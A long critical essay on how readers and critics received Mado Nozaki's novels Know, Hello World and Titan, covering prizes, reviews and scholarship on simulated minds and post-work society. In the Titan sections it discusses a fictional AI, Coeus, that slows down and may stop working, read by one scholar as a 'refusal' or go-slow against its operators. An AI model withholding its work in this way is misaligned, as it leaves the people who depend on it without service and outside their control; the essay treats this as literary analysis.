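# How Japanese readers and critics have received Mado Nozaki's fiction about AI and intelligence

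## Nozaki, the Japanese SF prizes, and the reception of Know (2013)

Mado Nozaki (野﨑まど) is a Japanese novelist and screenwriter. Much of his science fiction is about what intelligence might become. In *Know* (2013), people have brain implants; *Hello World* (2019) is set in a recorded world; and in *Titan* (2020), AI does nearly all work.

Nozaki, born in 1979 in Tokyo's Sumida ward, studied veterinary medicine at Azabu University. His first novel, *[E] Amrita*, won the newly created Media Works Bunko Award in 2009, as part of the 16th Dengeki Novel Prize, a contest known chiefly for light novels (popular fiction, usually illustrated, for young readers). He published *Know* with Hayakawa, the publisher most closely associated with SF in Japan. Between 2015 and 2017, Kodansha published his three-volume suspense series *Babylon*, in which a prosecutor investigating pharmaceutical fraud discovers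 a conspiracy to legalise suicide. He also wrote the animated television series *KADO: The Right Answer* (2017) and then the animated film of *Hello World*.

Most of these details come from *Mado Nozaki*, an unsigned and undated profile on the database site Animemanga. The profile describes him as known for plots that change direction halfway through and for geniuses pursuing an ultimate truth. It reports that *KADO* divided its audience, mainly over the later plot turns, while his original novels remained well regarded in literary circles. It cites no critics for these claims, so it is better evidence of his general reputation than of what any particular reader thought.

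### The prizes and the yearly poll

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, a professional body, has given the Nihon SF Taishō (Japan SF Award) since 1980. A jury chooses the winner from a shortlist. The award is comparable to the Nebula, given by the American SF writers' association, but it is open to far more than novels. Past winners include the television series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, a *Gamera* monster film and a history of controversies in Japanese SF. A shortlisted novel has therefore been judged comparable to work in other media, at least by people close to the trade. Jurors give their reasons in the jury's comments (*senpyō*, 選評), where they may admire a book's ideas and still vote against it.

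A federation of fan groups runs the Seiun Award and presents it at the annual Japan Science Fiction Convention, whose members vote. According to the encyclopedia article *Seiun Award*, it dates from 1970 and is the country's oldest SF award. It honours work from the previous calendar year, and File 770's *2024 seiun award nominees* (2024) lists nine categories. A nomination is good evidence that convention members are enthusiastic about a work, but rather poor evidence of what the wider paperback-buying public thinks of it.

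Fans and professionals sometimes honor the same books. *Rail Wars!, Irregular at magic high school Novels; Gundam Factory Yokohama Nominated* (Hodgkins, 2021), published by Anime News Network, lists the 2021 Seiun nominees, which included the works by Jyouji Hayashi and Hiroe Suga that shared the 41st Nihon SF Taishō. Nozaki's *Titan* and Takumi Toyoda's *Rail Wars!* were also nominated for the Seiun that year.

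*SF ga yomitai!* ("I want to read SF!") is a yearly guide, not a prize. It polls critics and writers to rank the year's best Japanese and translated SF. A high place means that many of these voters thought well of a book, but it doesn't show whether they valued the speculation, the plotting or the prose. Hayakawa publishes the guide and also published *Know*, which is a reason for some caution when a Hayakawa title does well. It isn't a reason to dismiss the poll, because the critics and writers cast the votes.

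### *Know*: the premise and the response

Hayakawa published *Know* in July 2013 as a 354-page paperback original in its Bunko JA series. According to the summary in the National Diet Library's catalogue entry for *Know*, the story is set in Kyoto in the 2080s, in a Japan transformed by information technology. The protagonist works for the government's Information Agency. In the network system he finds a message from his old teacher, a university professor who vanished without warning fourteen years earlier. The summary calls the message a "revelation" (啓示), a word with religious connotations in Japanese as in English, and ends as he follows it.

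The novel's central invention is the electronic leaf (*denshiyō*, 電子葉), an artificial lobe implanted in the brain. Society is divided by rank, which determines what information people can access, and the plot centers on a girl whose implant is far more powerful than the ordinary kind. The implant is a form of augmented intelligence, meaning human thinking extended by technology, so *Know* differs from AI fiction about machines that think for themselves. Because the device is inside a person, the novel raises questions about who gets the better implant and who decides what it may retrieve, rather than what a machine wants and whether people can control it.

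*Know* reached the shortlist of the 34th Nihon SF Taishō, according to the profile *Mado Nozaki*. This is the only sign of professional recognition on record for the book, and the source is weak. If the profile is right, this was a respectable result for a writer who had debuted through a light-novel contest only four years earlier.

The award went to Dempow Torishima's *Kaikin no to* (*Sisyphean*), which Tokyo Sogensha published a month after *Know*. In the National Diet Library's *皆勤の徒* entry, the publisher describes four stories full of grotesque coined words and a world nobody has seen before, with recommendations from Akira Hori, Nozomi Ōmori and Sanzō Kusaka. *Know*, by contrast, judging by its premise, begins in a real city with a civil servant as its hero. Publishers write such descriptions to sell books, so this difference doesn't show that the jury preferred strangeness to extrapolation.

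Apart from the shortlisting, there is little record of how *Know* was received. No jury comment, signed review or interview with Nozaki about the book has come to light, nor has a ranking in *SF ga yomitai!* or a nomination for the 2014 Seiun, for which a 2013 novel would have been eligible. It is therefore unclear whether its first critics read it as a forecast of augmented intelligence and state control of information, or as a puzzle with a metaphysical answer. The premise could support either reading. An Information Agency and a population sorted by access suggest a political forecast, while the missing professor and his "revelation" suggest a metaphysical puzzle, which also fits the general description of Nozaki's fiction as a pursuit of ultimate truth.

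## Hello World (2019): a film and novel about a recorded world

Nozaki set *Hello World*, which exists as a film and a novel, in Kyoto, as he had *Know*, but this time he wrote about a copied city instead of an enhanced brain. Tomohiko Ito, who had become known for *Sword Art Online*, an animated series about virtual worlds, directed the film from Nozaki's screenplay. JFDB's *HELLO WORLD*, an entry in a database of Japanese films, lists a running time of 98 minutes and a release date of 20 September 2019, with Toho as distributor and Graphinica as the animation studio.

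Nozaki's novel came out three months before the film. The National Diet Library's entry for Nozaki's *HELLO WORLD* (2019) describes a 333-page Shueisha paperback published that June and labels it the film's *gensaku* (原作), or original work. Loo (2020), in *Shoji Kawamori, Kia Asamiya, Naoyuki Kato Nominated for Seiun Sci-Fi Awards*, explains that the novel contains the film's original concept and that Nozaki wrote both; Shuka Matsuda later wrote a separate novelization. But the label needs some qualification, because Nozaki did not invent the plot alone, and praise or criticism of the story therefore applies to shared work. Clements (2023), in *Hello World*, an essay on the blog of the film's British distributor, quotes an interview in the magazine *Animage* in which Nozaki credited Ito and the producer, Katsuhiro Takei, with exhaustive planning meetings. He said the skeleton of the plot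 was already there when he began the script.

### A city inside a memory device

The story begins in 2027. Naomi Katagaki, a timid, bookish sixteen-year-old, chases a three-legged crow that has stolen his library book and meets a man nobody else can see. The man says he is Naomi, ten years older.

The visitor soon explains that the boy lives in a copy of Kyoto, not in the past as it first appears. A preservation project has recorded the city in minute detail in Alltale, a quantum computer with infinite memory. In the library's summary of the novel, the man tells the boy that he lives in a "recorded world" (記録世界). Unlike people in a film of a street, who can't do anything new, the people in Alltale's record go on thinking and choosing. This makes it a simulated world, one that exists as data or computation and whose inhabitants take it for real.

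The older Naomi has come to change one event. He tells the boy that he will fall in love with a classmate, Ruri Ichigyo, and that lightning will kill her at a festival three months later. He coaches the boy in courtship and gives him a glove that can create objects by rewriting the data around him. But Alltale has a maintenance system that restores any data that departs from the record, and its agents appear as huge figures in fox masks. When the boy keeps Ruri away from the festival, they transport her to where the lightning is due to strike, and he has to use the glove to save her.

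Then the older man abducts her. In his own world the lightning left Ruri in a coma, and he needed the recorded Ruri to reach the state of mind the original had been in so that he could use her data to wake the woman in the hospital. She wakes, but fox-masked figures appear in the hospital room, and he realises that his world, too, is a record inside Alltale. The boy arrives and, with the older man's help, sends Ruri home through a portal. The masked figures then turn on the two Naomis, and the older one sacrifices himself because there can be only one Naomi. The operators shut down the system that had held the record to its history, so the boy's Kyoto can continue as a world of its own.

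In the last scene, an adult Naomi wakes in a settlement on the Moon, and an adult Ruri greets him. This implies that he was the one in a coma and that she restored his mind from the record.

So the ending moves the real world outward twice, from the boy's Kyoto to the older man's and then to the Moon, and the plot doesn't establish that the Moon is the outermost level. The infinite memory makes this nesting possible, because an infinite store can hold a complete copy of itself along with other things, while a finite one can't. A record of Kyoto could therefore include a working Alltale with another Kyoto inside it.

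A month before the film opened, *Hello World Film Gets Spinoff Anime Another World* (Mateo, 2019) announced a three-part series from the older Naomi's point of view. The episodes are titled "Record 2027", "Record 2032" and "Record 2036". The later two years fall in what the film at first presents as the real world, so the titles gave attentive viewers a hint that this world is also a record.

### Whether a copy counts

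Suppose a machine makes a complete record of a woman on Monday and starts to run it. On Tuesday she dies in an accident, while the recorded woman carries on with her week and worries about the rent. Has the original woman survived? Does the recorded woman's worry matter as much as anybody else's? One could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The recorded woman might be a new person who only remembers having been the original, and it might still be wrong to wreck her life.

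The older Naomi's plan depends on two beliefs that are hard to reconcile. He must believe that the recorded Ruri is the same person as the patient, because otherwise he would be waking a stranger in her body. He must also believe that her life inside the record counts for little, since he removes her from it without asking. But if she is the woman he loves, she has the same claim to be consulted. Clements makes a similar criticism without the metaphysics, asking for whose benefit the hero is saving the girl. He describes the story as a duel between two rivals who each believe they are entitled to Ruri's attention, and notes that the older one may be remembering her wrongly.

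Nozaki answers mainly through the plot. The boy risks everything to return Ruri to a world he knows is data, because she lives there. By then the older man has learned that he is data too. This doesn't make his grief less serious, and he can no longer rank his own world above the boy's. Clements quotes the novel's closing line, "The vast empty pages of a new world awaited his next line", which presents the boy's future as fully his own, even though his world began as an archive.

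The Moon scene complicates this answer. Ruri seems to do for Naomi roughly what he did for her, taking a mind out of a record to revive a body, and this time the ending is happy. The difference may be that the recorded Ruri had a life to go back to, while the older Naomi had just given his up. On that reading, it was wrong to take Ruri away from the life she was living, but copying a mind is harmless in itself. The plot leaves open whether the man on the Moon is the one who died in the record or somebody else with his memories.

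### What Nozaki and Ito said about it

For the *Animage* piece, Nozaki pretended to have travelled back two weeks, from after the film's release, to interview himself about its success. He said that the team had the idea of three selves in different timelines, and of one person loved by two others, from the start. The three selves match the boy, the older man and the sleeper on the Moon, which suggests that the last scene was part of the original structure. Nozaki also said that he wanted viewers to recognise in Naomi the things they had worried about at sixteen. In the remarks that Clements quotes, he discusses sympathy and plotting but not computing.

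Ito's recorded comments are mostly about technique. According to Clements, he told the website Akiba Soken that he could not compete with American 3D animation and looked for a niche that Japanese studios could make their own. His solution was the "cel look", in which animators build figures in three dimensions and render them to resemble flat drawings. In an October 2019 interview that he and Takei gave to the website Animate Times, Ito named three pillars of the film: the drama between the present and future selves, an appealing character, and the depiction of an electronic world. The headline quotes one of the two men, without identifying him, as wanting to make audiences stretch themselves even if people called the film difficult. The wording suggests that the makers knew or expected that some Japanese viewers would find the story hard to follow.

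The crew spent two days in Kyoto in December 2018 to check the setting. They visited Fushimi Inari Shrine, Kyoto Tower, ordinary classrooms and a school rooftop, and interviewed high school students about their daily lives. They used the Horikawa Gojo district as a reference for layouts and 3D models. No comparable account of anyone checking the physics or the computer science has been found.

No interview has turned up in which Nozaki, Ito or Takei names Greg Egan, the Australian writer known for stories about copied minds, as a model. Egan is an obvious comparison, and Japanese fans were reading him at the time. File 770's *2020 seiun awards nominees* lists two of his stories in translation, "Bit Players" and "Uncanny Valley", on the same year's Seiun ballot as *Hello World*. The nominations are evidence of the voters' tastes, but they don't establish that Egan influenced the film.

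### The reviews

No Japanese-language review of the film has been found, nor any review of the novel in any language. The only review found from a Japan-based newspaper is Matt Schley's, which the English-language *Japan Times* published the day before the film opened. The Rotten Tomatoes page for *Hello World* lists his score of 3.5 out of 5 and an excerpt crediting much of the characters' charm to their designer, Yukiko Horiguchi. Schley thought the concept would either thrill or frustrate people, and he commended Ito and Nozaki for keeping a complicated story grounded. In these comments he praises the writing and the drawing but says little about whether recorded people matter.

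Critics writing in English for readers abroad had more to say. Their comments don't represent Japanese opinion, but they show which parts of the story prompted argument.

Morrissy's Anime News Network review, *Hello World*, gave the film a C+ overall, with a B for animation and a C for story. Morrissy enjoyed the awkward romance between two introverts and found it interesting that the film reveals the simulation early instead of saving it for the big twist. But Morrissy complained that, after the reveal, the explanations of the world seemed to be there to move the plot along, the side characters barely mattered, and the second half reduced Kyoto to a few lifeless landmarks. Morrissy compared the film to *KADO*, Nozaki's earlier television series, as a work full of good concepts that disappoints by the end. Viewers had reportedly split over the later plot turns of *KADO* too.

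Morrissy wondered whether the emptiness was deliberate. The older Naomi's world turns out to be another record, but that alone doesn't explain why it should look artificial, because the boy's Kyoto is also a record and Morrissy found that it looked more or less like the real city.

Windows on Worlds' review, *Hello World (ハロー・ワールド, Tomohiko Ito, 2019)*, pays more attention to identity. The reviewer observes that Naomi can't trust even himself once he is "merely data" and so perhaps endlessly expendable, and finds it odd that the news hardly troubles him. The reviewer also points out that the older man's rescue spoils the archive, because an altered record no longer preserves the city, and asks why one would train a nervous teenager for three months when one could alter the code. The reviewer allows that the Moon scene may explain such gaps as the distortions of a damaged human memory, but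 still calls the parting scene baffling, and concludes that the film is a coming-of-age romance at heart.

Buzz's *hello world film review*, from Britain, is more positive. Its critic considered the film a substantial piece of science fiction about analogue and digital technology, the moral character people assign to each, and our relationship to our past selves, though the ending seemed drawn out. According to the excerpt on Rotten Tomatoes, Melalin Mahavongtrakul of the *Bangkok Post* admitted to not understanding parts of the film but still enjoyed aspects of it.

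The publicity encouraged audiences to expect a romance. Hodgkins, in *Hello World Original Anime Film's 1st Special Video Streamed*, reported that the film was billed as a "sci-fi love story". Penguin's *HELLO WORLD* (2021), a listing for the English translation of the novel, puts the high school love story before the science fiction. It also calls the film critically acclaimed, which overstates the praise in the reviews above.

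### The prizes

Convention members nominated both versions for the 2020 Seiun Awards. Locus' *2020 Seiun Awards Winners* (2020) lists seven contenders for best Japanese novel. Four came from Hayakawa, while Nozaki's came from Shueisha, a general publisher. Issui Ogawa's *Tenmei no Shirube* (*Signposts to the Stars*) won. Ogawa's entry was an entire series, so the loss is weak evidence about the quality of Nozaki's single paperback. Dempow Torishima, whose *Sisyphean* had won the Nihon SF Taishō the year *Know* came out, also lost.

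The film competed in the Media category of the Seiun Awards. *Weathering With You, Promare, Hello World Films Nominated for Seiun Sci-Fi Awards* (Hodgkins, 2020) lists eight nominees in the category, including Makoto Shinkai's *Weathering With You* and the video game *13 Sentinels: Aegis Rim*. The television series *Astra Lost in Space* won (Anime News Network, 2020). *Hello World* won the users' choice award for computer animation at the 2019 CG World Awards, and the Sitges Film Festival in Spain nominated it for best animated feature.

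## Titan (2020): an overworked AI and the question of what work is

The machine in Nozaki's *Titan* is a character who has a breakdown, whereas the computer in *Hello World* is mostly a setting for a story about the people recorded inside it. Goodreads' *TITAN* dates the first edition to 22 April 2020, seven years after *Know*. This time his publisher was Kodansha, which had also published *Babylon*.

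*Titan* is set in 2205, when a worldwide AI network of the same name provides housing, transport, entertainment and health care for 12.5 billion people, and even finds them romantic partners. The network consists of twelve supercomputers named after the children of Gaia and Uranus in Greek myth, and its mobile machines, called phalanges, do the physical labour. People no longer need jobs to live, and they spend their time dancing, reading, shopping or raising children. According to Lazic's *TITAN*, a review for the website Anime Corner, the few people who still have jobs look after Titan, and the United Nations Development Programme runs the system and secretly rules the world.

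Seika Naishō has no job. She studies psychology as a hobby, writes about it and presents her work to small audiences. Through Titan's matchmaking service she meets Narain Srivastava, who does have a job and wants her to become a therapist to Coeus, one of the twelve computers, which is slowing down. Penguin Random House's listing for the Seven Seas English edition calls this a job offer, but Brookins (2022), in *Jake Casella Brookins Reviews Titan by Mado Nozaki*, notes that Seika is blackmailed into it with a false rape charge. So in a world that has supposedly abolished the need to work, Seika is forced into her first job, to treat a computer that never agreed to its own.

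### Why Coeus needs a personality

The engineers can't find a fault in Coeus's hardware. The problem is in the core of the system, which Lazic describes as a gigantic brain. Counselling requires a patient who can describe their feelings, and Coeus can't do this at first because it has no personality, so a programmer called Lei creates a program that lets it manifest one. JD, who reviewed the novel for the website A-to-J Connections, places the start of the therapy in the second of the book's six parts.

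Lei's program may let Coeus express suffering he already had, or it may make him able to suffer in the first place. The order of events favours the first reading, because Coeus slows down before he has a personality, and in JD's account the project's staff already suspect depression when they call Seika in. But an ordinary overloaded computer would also slow down, so at that stage "depression" is a guess based on how people behave. The staff can diagnose it properly only once Coeus has a personality they can question, and by then they have also given him the ability to mind his situation, so the treatment could conceivably make him worse.

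The personality begins as a child, and Seika watches him grow up. JD compares their bond to that of a mother and son. The people who recruited Seika want Coeus back in service, but she comes to believe that he is depressed and doesn't want to work any more. Lazic thinks she has also become too attached to him, and she ends up telling him that he can do whatever he wants.

A company doctor can face the same conflict when a job is making an employee ill. The best advice may be to leave, even though the company is paying for it. Unlike most companies, though, Seika's employer can't replace the worker. If Coeus stops, a large part of the system that keeps everyone alive may stop too.

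### What the two of them conclude about work

Neither Seika, who has never had a job before, nor Coeus, who has only ever worked, is well placed to say what work is. Brookins describes them talking about artistic creation and the physics of heat, and learning to cook for each other.

The physics is relevant because the Japanese word *shigoto* (仕事), like the English "work", covers both a job and a quantity in mechanics. In the simplest case, when a constant force moves something in the direction of the force, work is the force multiplied by the distance. Heat is also a transfer of energy, but it results from a difference in temperature, and an engine running in a cycle can turn only part of the heat it takes in into work. The mechanical definition of work leaves out wages, effort and purpose, which makes it attractive in a world without wages. It can't be the whole answer, though, because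 by this definition a falling rock does work and a night watchman who sits still and stays alert does hardly any.

Unlike the rock, art has a purpose, because a painter deliberately makes something, whether or not anybody pays for it. But Titan also produces stories, art and films, so art isn't work that only people do in 2205.

Cooking is perhaps the most revealing of these examples. Titan could presumably give Seika any meal she wanted, so nobody needs her or Coeus to cook. The meal still matters because one of them made it for the other. On this reading, work is something a person does for somebody, and a job is one way of organising it. Seika was already working in this sense before Narain appeared, since she wrote and gave talks for an audience, although nobody employed her.

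According to Lazic, Coeus ultimately wishes to find meaning in his work, so he may have been failing because he could see no point in what he was doing. The other possible explanation is exhaustion. Michielsen's conference abstract, *Post-Work Worlds*, describes an AI avatar worn out by endless labour. A tired worker needs rest, but someone who sees no point in a job needs a reason to do it or a different job.

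Seika's permission is a rough test of whether Coeus was only tired. If he was, the freedom to stop should have been enough. But he still wants something from work after she tells him he may do as he likes, so exhaustion can't be the full explanation. The two causes may also have made each other worse, because Coeus had none of the evenings and weekends that help a person put up with a pointless job.

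Lazic found this conclusion disappointing, arguing that there must be more to life than fulfilment at work and that a long search for meaning shouldn't end with something people already have today. One could reply that work, unlike for a person with a job, has been Coeus's entire existence, so for him the meaning of work and the meaning of life are nearly the same question.

The problem with that reply is that people built Coeus to serve them, and it is convenient for them if he wants to find meaning in serving. Because they designed him, his contentment is poor evidence that the arrangement is fair. Lazic doesn't raise this problem, but it strengthens the complaint about the ending. Coeus's view may deserve more weight because he reached it after a period of growing up, in conversation with somebody who had told him he was free to go.

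Lazic also complains that, apart from Narain, readers meet nobody who has lost out in this society, and that even his misfortune is presented as something he wanted. If the novel is meant to test whether people can live well without jobs, it would help to see somebody for whom the arrangement has failed. JD liked the book much more and thought it brought both the plot and its main questions to a satisfying conclusion.

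### A superintelligence that falls ill

Titan is clearly a superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond that of any human, since it runs nearly everything people once ran for themselves and does so well enough to end war and scarcity. But the term describes only ability, not what such a mind wants or how mature it is. Coeus can manage his share of the world's affairs and still have the personality of a child.

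Unlike the machine in a familiar kind of AI story, Coeus does not turn against its makers. Lazic regards the network as sincerely trying to serve and protect people, and the problem is Coeus's own condition. JD sums up the premise as the question of what would happen if AI had mental illness "just like we do".

Coeus may still do as much harm by stopping work as a rebel could by attacking, because nobody can replace him. Hardly anybody in 2205 has ever had a job, so there is no workforce ready to take over. The staff can't solve the problem by deleting his personality either, because he was already slowing down before he had one.

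Neither Lazic nor JD gives away the final scenes, but the situation they describe fairly clearly implies that people can't order Coeus to recover. If he goes on working because he finds meaning in it, people's comfort depends on his continuing to find it, and they will have to care about how he is doing. That relationship is more equal than the one they had when they thought of Titan as equipment, but it is also less secure for them.

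"Servant" may also be the wrong word for an AI that arranges people's homes and partners and monitors them constantly. The publishing-trade summary in the National Diet Library's entry for the 2023 paperback calls Titan the AI that "governs" (統治する) society. JD likens Titan to a benevolent child of the Sibyl System, the network in the animated series *Psycho-Pass* that judges whether citizens are likely to commit crimes. Lazic also noticed the resemblance and perhaps wanted more of it.

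Nozaki had already imagined a controlled society in *Know*, where the system is unfair by design because a person's rank determines what information they can access. Titan appears to treat people generously, and the clearest coercion in the story is the blackmail of Seika to get the AI working again.

The Japanese summary and the English listing also differ on the central event. The English listing describes a "sudden and inexplicable malfunction" of the network, but in the Japanese summary Titan "evolves" (進化した) and humanity enters a new phase. Both descriptions fit Coeus, who is ill and growing up at the same time. However, an English reader starts the book expecting a repair, while a Japanese reader has reason to expect a lasting change in Titan.

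### The response in Japan

No signed Japanese review of *Titan* has come to light, so it is unknown whether Japanese critics noticed or disputed Nozaki's choice of a caring, unhappy machine. No interview has been found in which Nozaki explains why he wrote about work or how he pictures a machine's mind. A place in *SF ga yomitai!* and a nomination for the Yoshikawa Eiji Prize for New Writers, a general literary award, are also unconfirmed. The available evidence comes from prizes and sales.

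Convention members nominated *Titan* for the 2021 Seiun Award for best Japanese novel but gave the prize to Jōji Hayashi's *Military Logistics of Star System Izumo*, which Locus' *2021 Seiun Awards Winners* (2021) lists as a work in nine volumes. This was the second year running that a single book by Nozaki lost to a complete series. The nine contenders included another AI novel, Jinzō Takeda's book about using AI to commit the perfect crime and make a billion yen.

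*Titan* was also eligible for the 41st Nihon SF Taishō, which covered works released between September 2019 and August 2020. File 770's *45th Japan SF Grand Prize* (2025), a page that also covers earlier years, names the jurors as Sanzō Kusaka, Mari Kotani, Yumiko Shirai, Gakuto Mikumo and Hiroyuki Morioka. Whether *Titan* was a finalist remains unconfirmed, and no jury comment on it has turned up. The jurors and the convention members both honoured Hayashi, who shared the jury's prize with Hiroe Suga, and both showed an interest in Chinese SF. The jury gave a special award to Tōya Tachihara for translating and introducing it, and the convention members chose Cixin Liu's *The Dark Forest*, which Tachihara had helped to translate, as best translated novel.

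The library entry is more useful for *Know*. Its biographical note on Nozaki lists the novel's nomination for the 34th Nihon SF Taishō, which supports the claim in the Animemanga profile. It also lists a nomination for the Daigaku Dokushojin Taishō, a prize chosen by university literary clubs. The second nomination suggests that *Know* had found student readers as well as professional ones.

*Titan* seems to have reached a wide readership. Michielsen calls it a bestseller and reports that bookshops promoted it with the idea that AI has made most human work obsolete. In January 2023 Kodansha reissued it in its Taiga series as a 460-page paperback, whose summary opens with the question of why we work (私たちは、何故、働くのか). The booksellers and the publisher evidently expected the subject of work to attract people who might not pick up a novel about a computer. The Japanese record gives less support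 to the English listing's description of the book as "critically acclaimed."

The two reviewers writing in English for anime fans disagree about how well Nozaki handled the story. Lazic gave it 3.5 out of 5, praising Nozaki's worldbuilding but finding some passages drawn out and repetitive, and every character except Seika and Coeus underdeveloped. JD thought the small cast gave each character room for a distinct voice. JD was still annoyed by the ending of *KADO*, in which sudden revelations replaced the negotiations that had made the series interesting, but found that the twists in *Titan* followed naturally from the characters and events.

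## Since 2022: translation, scholarship and comparison with other Japanese AI fiction

Evan Ward's English translation of *Titan* came out in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its first reviewers in English focused more on jobs than on chatbots. Lazic thought the timing was good because people were arguing about the "Great Resignation", a wave of workers leaving their jobs, and "quiet quitting", doing no more than a job requires.

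The most developed arguments about the novel's treatment of work come from Brookins, a Chicago bookseller who reviewed it for the American SF magazine *Locus*, and Michielsen, a scholar at the University of Hong Kong. Neither is a Japanese critic writing for Japanese readers. They disagree about whether the novel offers much insight into economics.

### Work without an economy

Michielsen wrote a paper on *Titan* for the 2026 conference of the European Association for Japanese Studies. Only the abstract has been found, and it gives the paper's conclusions without the close reading that supports them.

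The paper compares the novel with Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for a future built around AI, robots and data. According to Michielsen, the government presents this technology as a way to cope with ageing, labour shortages and overwork, so that fewer workers can keep society going. Masashi Santō of the Mitsubishi Research Institute estimates that Japan will lack 1.9 million workers in 2035 even if companies automate more (*AI時代、私たちはどう働く*, "How Will We Work in the Age of AI?", a 2024 magazine issue from the Recruit Works Institute). In *Titan*, by contrast, machines have made workers unnecessary.

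That makes the world of 2205 a post-work society, one in which people no longer need jobs to live. The economist Tomohiro Inoue, whom Works interviewed, worries instead about mass unemployment, in which people still need wages but can't earn them. He expects AI to take over office work that consists of carrying out instructions. People would keep creative work, at which only a gifted few can succeed; hands-on jobs such as care work, which pay badly; and "ghost work", the hidden tasks that keep AI running. Inoue therefore supports a basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

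Inoue (2025), in *AI失業は深刻化するか？* ("Will AI Unemployment Become Serious?"), argues that AI comes closer to behaving like a person as it advances, whereas a steam engine never does, however much engineers improve it. Inoue is responding to economists, who often say that the jobs lost to steam engines were a local and temporary problem. If Inoue is right, a society moving toward the one in Nozaki's *Titan* would have to decide how people without wages get a share of what the machines produce, a decision made long before the novel begins.

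Michielsen finds three competing futures in the novel: machines provide plenty for everybody, market hierarchies survive and give people status without labour, and a system optimises people's lives without their consent. The abstract doesn't link these futures to scenes. The free housing and transport clearly match the future of plenty. Titan's constant monitoring fits the loss of consent, although the people who blackmail Seika into the job override her consent more plainly than Titan does. The surviving hierarchy is harder to match to the novel, because the few people with jobs form an elite of sorts but work for their position.

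The abstract also stresses the hidden labour of programmers, data workers and caregivers behind automated abundance. In *Titan*, Lei is a programmer and Seika is a kind of caregiver, but no reviewer mentions a data worker.

Hidden labour of this kind is easy to find in present-day Japan. Works interviewed a man in his forties who delivers parcels for Amazon in Yokosuka through a chain of subcontractors. He works about thirteen hours a day for a flat 18,000 yen and pays for his own petrol and repairs. In 2021 Amazon brought in an AI app that sets drivers' routes, and he says the number of parcels nearly doubled within a year. He now delivers about 200 a day and thinks 140 would be reasonable. Amazon maintains that it doesn't employ such drivers.

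Whether the same criticism applies in 2205 depends on how complete the automation is. If Titan's mobile machines carry the parcels and are repaired by other machines, automation has eliminated the driver's job rather than hidden it. Michielsen's claim is strongest for the work of keeping Titan well, because people still do that work and the public knows little about it.

Michielsen describes Coeus's trouble as a "refusal of frictionless governance" and puts the word "malfunction" in quotation marks. Seika and the staff come to see Coeus as a depressed patient, but "refusal" suggests something closer to a go-slow, in which workers stay at their posts but do less. The two can look the same to a manager, but the difference matters to the worker because depression calls for treatment and a go-slow for negotiation. Seika eventually offers to let Coeus do whatever he wants, which would be a sensible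 response in either case.

Brookins sees much less in the book. He finds its lack of any socioeconomic thinking impossible to overlook, and he finds it telling that Coeus, who holds all human knowledge, seems not to know the labour theory of value. In that theory, a product's value depends on the labour that society needs to make it. In Marx's version, a machine passes on the value of the labour that went into building it, but only living workers create new value.

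Seika and Coeus could have discussed what Marx's theory implies about Coeus. If he is a machine, nearly everything he makes is worthless in Marx's sense, however useful it may be, and his exhaustion is wear and tear. If he is a worker, he produces a large part of the world's wealth and receives nothing for it. The novel's question about what Coeus is would then also be about what people owe him. In the novel, they talk about art and heat, which can help explain why a particular piece of work is worth doing, but they don't discuss who decides what gets made or who benefits.

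Brookins is probably right about the conversations. Michielsen's reading has more support in the plot, which includes secret rulers and a tiny employed elite. A novel can portray a hierarchy that its characters never analyse. But Michielsen's word for how the novel treats hidden labour, "insists", seems too strong, because readers meet almost nobody who has lost out, as Lazic complained.

Brookins also objects that *Titan* leaves out climate change, although its people live in what he calls decadent consumption. A short reader's note on jessamyn.info makes the same objection. Brookins is also reminded of SF from the 1940s and 1950s by the prominence of Freud and Jung and by a mistaken picture of evolution as a ladder. He likes the book's quiet and compares it to Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, a gentle American novella about a monk and a robot. The comparison suggests that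 *Titan* will suit readers who want to spend time with two thoughtful characters better than those who want a theory of work.

Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a Japanese legal scholar also writing in Works, comes nearer to Nozaki's own concern. He considers a future in which technology platforms pay people for the data they produce by scrolling and posting, so that this "data labour" becomes a kind of basic income that everyone could live on. Yamamoto doubts that this would satisfy the Japanese constitution, which protects the right to work and the freedom to choose an occupation. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that an occupation is where people make full use of their individuality and is bound up with their worth as persons, a description that doesn't fit supplying data to a machine for money.

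On this view, something is missing in 2205 even though nobody is poor. One could object that Seika uses her abilities fully as an unpaid psychologist, and that her worth as a person hardly depends on having an employer. This is a good objection for Seika, who has an audience, but it may be less help to people whose talents interest no one once Titan does everything better. Yamamoto suggests that the state might one day have to reserve a minimum share of jobs in an occupation for people. Nozaki's characters look for the value of work in what one person does for another, which a quota could not provide.

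### Custodians, overseers and chatbots

Other Japanese writers have imagined different relations between people and machines. In Hiroshi Yamamoto's *The Stories of Ibis* (2006), androids have inherited the Earth, and an android named Ibis tells stories to one of the remaining humans. Michielsen groups it with Issui Ogawa's *The Lord of the Sands of Time* as fiction in which machines are custodians of history. Alltale, the computer in *Hello World*, is also a custodian, but it only stores history, whereas Ibis chooses what to tell and to whom.

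Hiromi Kawakami's *Under the Eye of the Big Bird* (2016) takes place in a far future where the last humans live in small, scattered communities under observation. Michielsen calls the AI in it a "dispersed overseer", a phrase that would also fit Titan. But Kawakami's humans are dying out, while Nozaki's are more numerous than ever, and his plot is about the overseer's health rather than theirs. In Yamamoto's and Kawakami's fiction, humans have become the weaker party, to be remembered or looked after. Nozaki's humans are just as dependent, but one of them has to look after the machine.

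Rie Qudan's *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, which won the Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, portrays AI as an everyday tool. According to Publishers Weekly's *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* (2025), the heroine, Sara Machina, is an architect who designs a comfortable high-rise prison in Tokyo, inspired by a sociologist who regards criminals as victims. She uses a chatbot to work through her doubts, and her boyfriend, Takt, uses one to correspond with an American journalist. In *The novel that turned ChatGPT panic into art*, Thorbecke (2025) quotes Sara's complaint that the chatbot likes to "mansplain" things she never asked about. Sara also thinks it has stolen other people's words for so long that it feels no shame.

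In *Little Idiosyncrasies and Large Language Models*, an essay in the *Sydney Review of Books*, Suter notes that the chatbot's conventional answers give Sara little satisfaction and that Takt is better company. In Qudan's earlier novella *Schoolgirl*, a lonely mother talks to a voice assistant at home, but she and her teenage daughter finally start to understand each other through a short story by Osamu Dazai. In both books the machine is always available to talk and the most important conversations are between people, whereas in *Titan* the most important conversation is with the machine.

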